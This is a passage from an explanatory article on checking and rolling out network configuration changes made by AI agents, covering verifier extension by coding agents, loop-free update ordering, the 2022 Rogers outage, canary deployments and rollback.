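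Protogeros and colleagues try to get both advantages by having a coding agent extend the verifier. For each test network, the verifier's model must allow exactly the routes that a trusted reference computes. Whenever the two differ, the agent edits the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each added three missing features this way, for $19 to $42 per feature, and the verifier's model ended up fully matching the reference.

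The reference was real router software for only one of the three features and Batfish for the other two, so the agents would have copied any mistake in Batfish. Passing the tests was also weak evidence that the model was right, because in five of the six runs, new tests exposed errors in a model that had passed all earlier ones.

Models that gave the same answers differed greatly in speed. On a network of 18 routers, one version checked all single-link failures in 0.16 seconds, while another had not finished after 20 minutes. A gate that used the slow version would have to refuse the plan. A simple instruction to make the slow version scale cut its time to 0.4 seconds.

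Finally, reachability means only that packets can arrive, so a change that moves all traffic onto one small link can pass every test described here. To catch the overload, the operator needs a traffic forecast as well as the paths.

### While the change is taking effect

Verifiers such as Batfish analyse the state the network reaches once the routers have settled on their new paths. Before that, some routers use the new configuration and others the old one, and the combination may fail even if each configuration works on its own.

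Suppose the three routers now form a triangle, with no firewall, and the operator wants to service the link between R2 and R3. R1 currently reaches the servers through R2. After the change, R1 should send traffic directly to R3, and R2 should send it through R1.

| State | R1 sends to | R2 sends to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | R2 | R3 | Packets arrive |
| R2 changes first | R2 | R1 | Packets loop |
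| R1 changes first | R3 | R3 | Packets arrive |
| After | R3 | R1 | Packets arrive |

Changing R1 first causes no problems, but if R2 changes first, the two routers pass each packet back and forth until it expires. *Survey of Consistent Software-Defined Network Updates* (2016) describes such loops and black holes, where a packet reaches a router that has no route for it.

A controller that sets the forwarding rules itself can prevent both by choosing the order in which it updates the routers. *The Augmentation-Speed Tradeoff for Consistent Network Updates* (2022) gives two conditions for avoiding black holes. A router that is only on the new path must get its rule before the routers that will send to it switch, and a router that is only on the old path must keep its rule until the routers that used to send to it have switched.

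To save time, the controller can update several routers in one round and wait until all of them have finished. Routers in a round may update in any order, so every possible combination of updated and not-yet-updated routers has to be free of loops. According to *Two Rounds Are Already Hard for Loop-Free Updates of Routing Trees* (2026), finding a short schedule is computationally hard in the worst case, even with only two rounds. For a handful of routers, though, a program can try all the schedules.

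Another method avoids the search. The controller installs the new rules alongside the old ones, then has the edge routers mark each incoming packet with a version number, so that every packet follows either the old rules or the new ones along its whole path. During the change, the routers need enough memory for both sets, and neither method by itself prevents a link from becoming overloaded.

The operator has less control when routers compute paths themselves. *Hybrid SDN Evolution* (2021) explains that nothing guarantees when or in what order the routers learn about a change, so short disruptions are possible. Checking after every action in a plan does not help if a single action, such as changing a link cost, makes dozens of routers recalculate.

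### A deleted filter at Rogers

On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of the Canadian operator Rogers lost mobile and fixed-line service, many of them for about a day. Most could not call 9-1-1. Canada's telecom regulator later published Xona Partners' review, *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), with many technical details removed.

Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. At 4:43 a.m., while cleaning up the configuration, staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which sit between the customers' networks and the core. The filter had limited which BGP routes these routers passed on through OSPF. Without it, they passed on the full internet routing table. The core routers had no limit on how much routing information they would accept, so they ran out of processing power and memory and began to fail within two minutes.

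A graph of elements and links would have shown no difference, because the deletion removed no router and no cable. A verifier might also have passed the change, because more routes generally make more destinations reachable and the usual tests do not check whether a router has enough memory for its table. Comparing the number of OSPF routes before and after would have revealed the problem, if the verifier modelled the filter correctly. But a passed check guarantees only what the rules cover, and someone would have had to think of a rule on the number of routes.

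Rogers had a process for catching risky changes, which rated the upgrade as high risk at first and later phases as medium. By the sixth phase, an algorithm that took earlier successes into account had lowered the rating to low, so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from more senior people. But the earlier phases had involved different changes, so their success was little evidence that deleting a routing filter would be safe.

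Operators could easily repeat this mistake with agents, since several plan to extend an agent's authority as it earns trust. A hundred successful slice moves should not lower the scrutiny of the agent's first edit to a routing filter, because they are evidence only about slice moves.

Xona Partners conclude that a limit on the core routers could have prevented the failure. Such a limit complements a gate well because it does not depend on anyone predicting the effect of a change. Rogers has since added this protection.

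### Small steps and a way back

Checks made before a change can't predict everything, so operators also limit the damage from changes that go wrong. Bilal and colleagues recommend that an agent first apply a change to a small part of the network, called a canary, and check the result before continuing. If the measurements get worse, the agent restores the previous configuration.

A canary can miss rare problems. Suppose a change breaks one session in 1,000, and the canary carries 500 sessions. The probability that none of them fails is

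0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61,

so the canary will probably look healthy. A problem that depends on load may also stay hidden if the operator makes the change at night, as Rogers did, and appear only when people wake up.

The damage may also spread beyond the canary. OSPF distributes routing information to every router in an area, so deleting the filter on a single distribution router might have been enough to overload many core routers. A canary contains a change only if the rest of the network does not react to it, and the network often does react to routing changes. Testing routing changes on a laboratory copy of the network is safer, provided that the copy carries as many routes as the real network.

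Monitoring has to measure the right thing and keep working during a failure. Rogers' management network depended on the core that had crashed, so engineers could not reach the routers remotely or read their error logs, and they needed about 14 hours to find the cause. If an agent monitors its changes over the network it is changing, a change that breaks the network can also cut off the agent's measurements. Missing data should therefore trigger a rollback rather than a longer wait.

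Many routers can restore their old configuration on their own if an engineer doesn't confirm a change within a set time. Rogers had not switched this feature on, though Xona Partners say it is unclear whether it would have helped. It would probably have restored the filter and stopped the flood unless someone had already confirmed the change, but the core routers would still have had to recover from the crash.

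A rollback also requires knowing which change to reverse. Rogers had made several changes in the same maintenance window, and its engineers first concentrated on the wrong one. Agents could make the right change much harder to identify, because they can produce many changes in an hour and several agents may work at once. After each change, an operator can require a pause long enough for measurements to show its effect before the same part of the network is changed again.

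Restoring the old configuration may not restore the old state either. When a mobile network comes back, millions of phones try to register at the same time and can overload it again. Rogers had learned this from an outage in 2021, so in 2022 it limited how many phones could register at once. An agent that automatically reversed a change without such a limit could cause a second outage.

Bilal and colleagues therefore argue that agent tests should include rollback. Testers specify in advance which measurements count as a failure, what the agent must do and how quickly, then inject faults to see whether it does.

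Rollback cannot undo some actions. An AMF restart does not change the configuration, so restoring the previous configuration has no effect, and the sessions it interrupted are already lost. The operator has to prevent such a restart, either with a rule like the one on registered devices or by requiring a person's approval.
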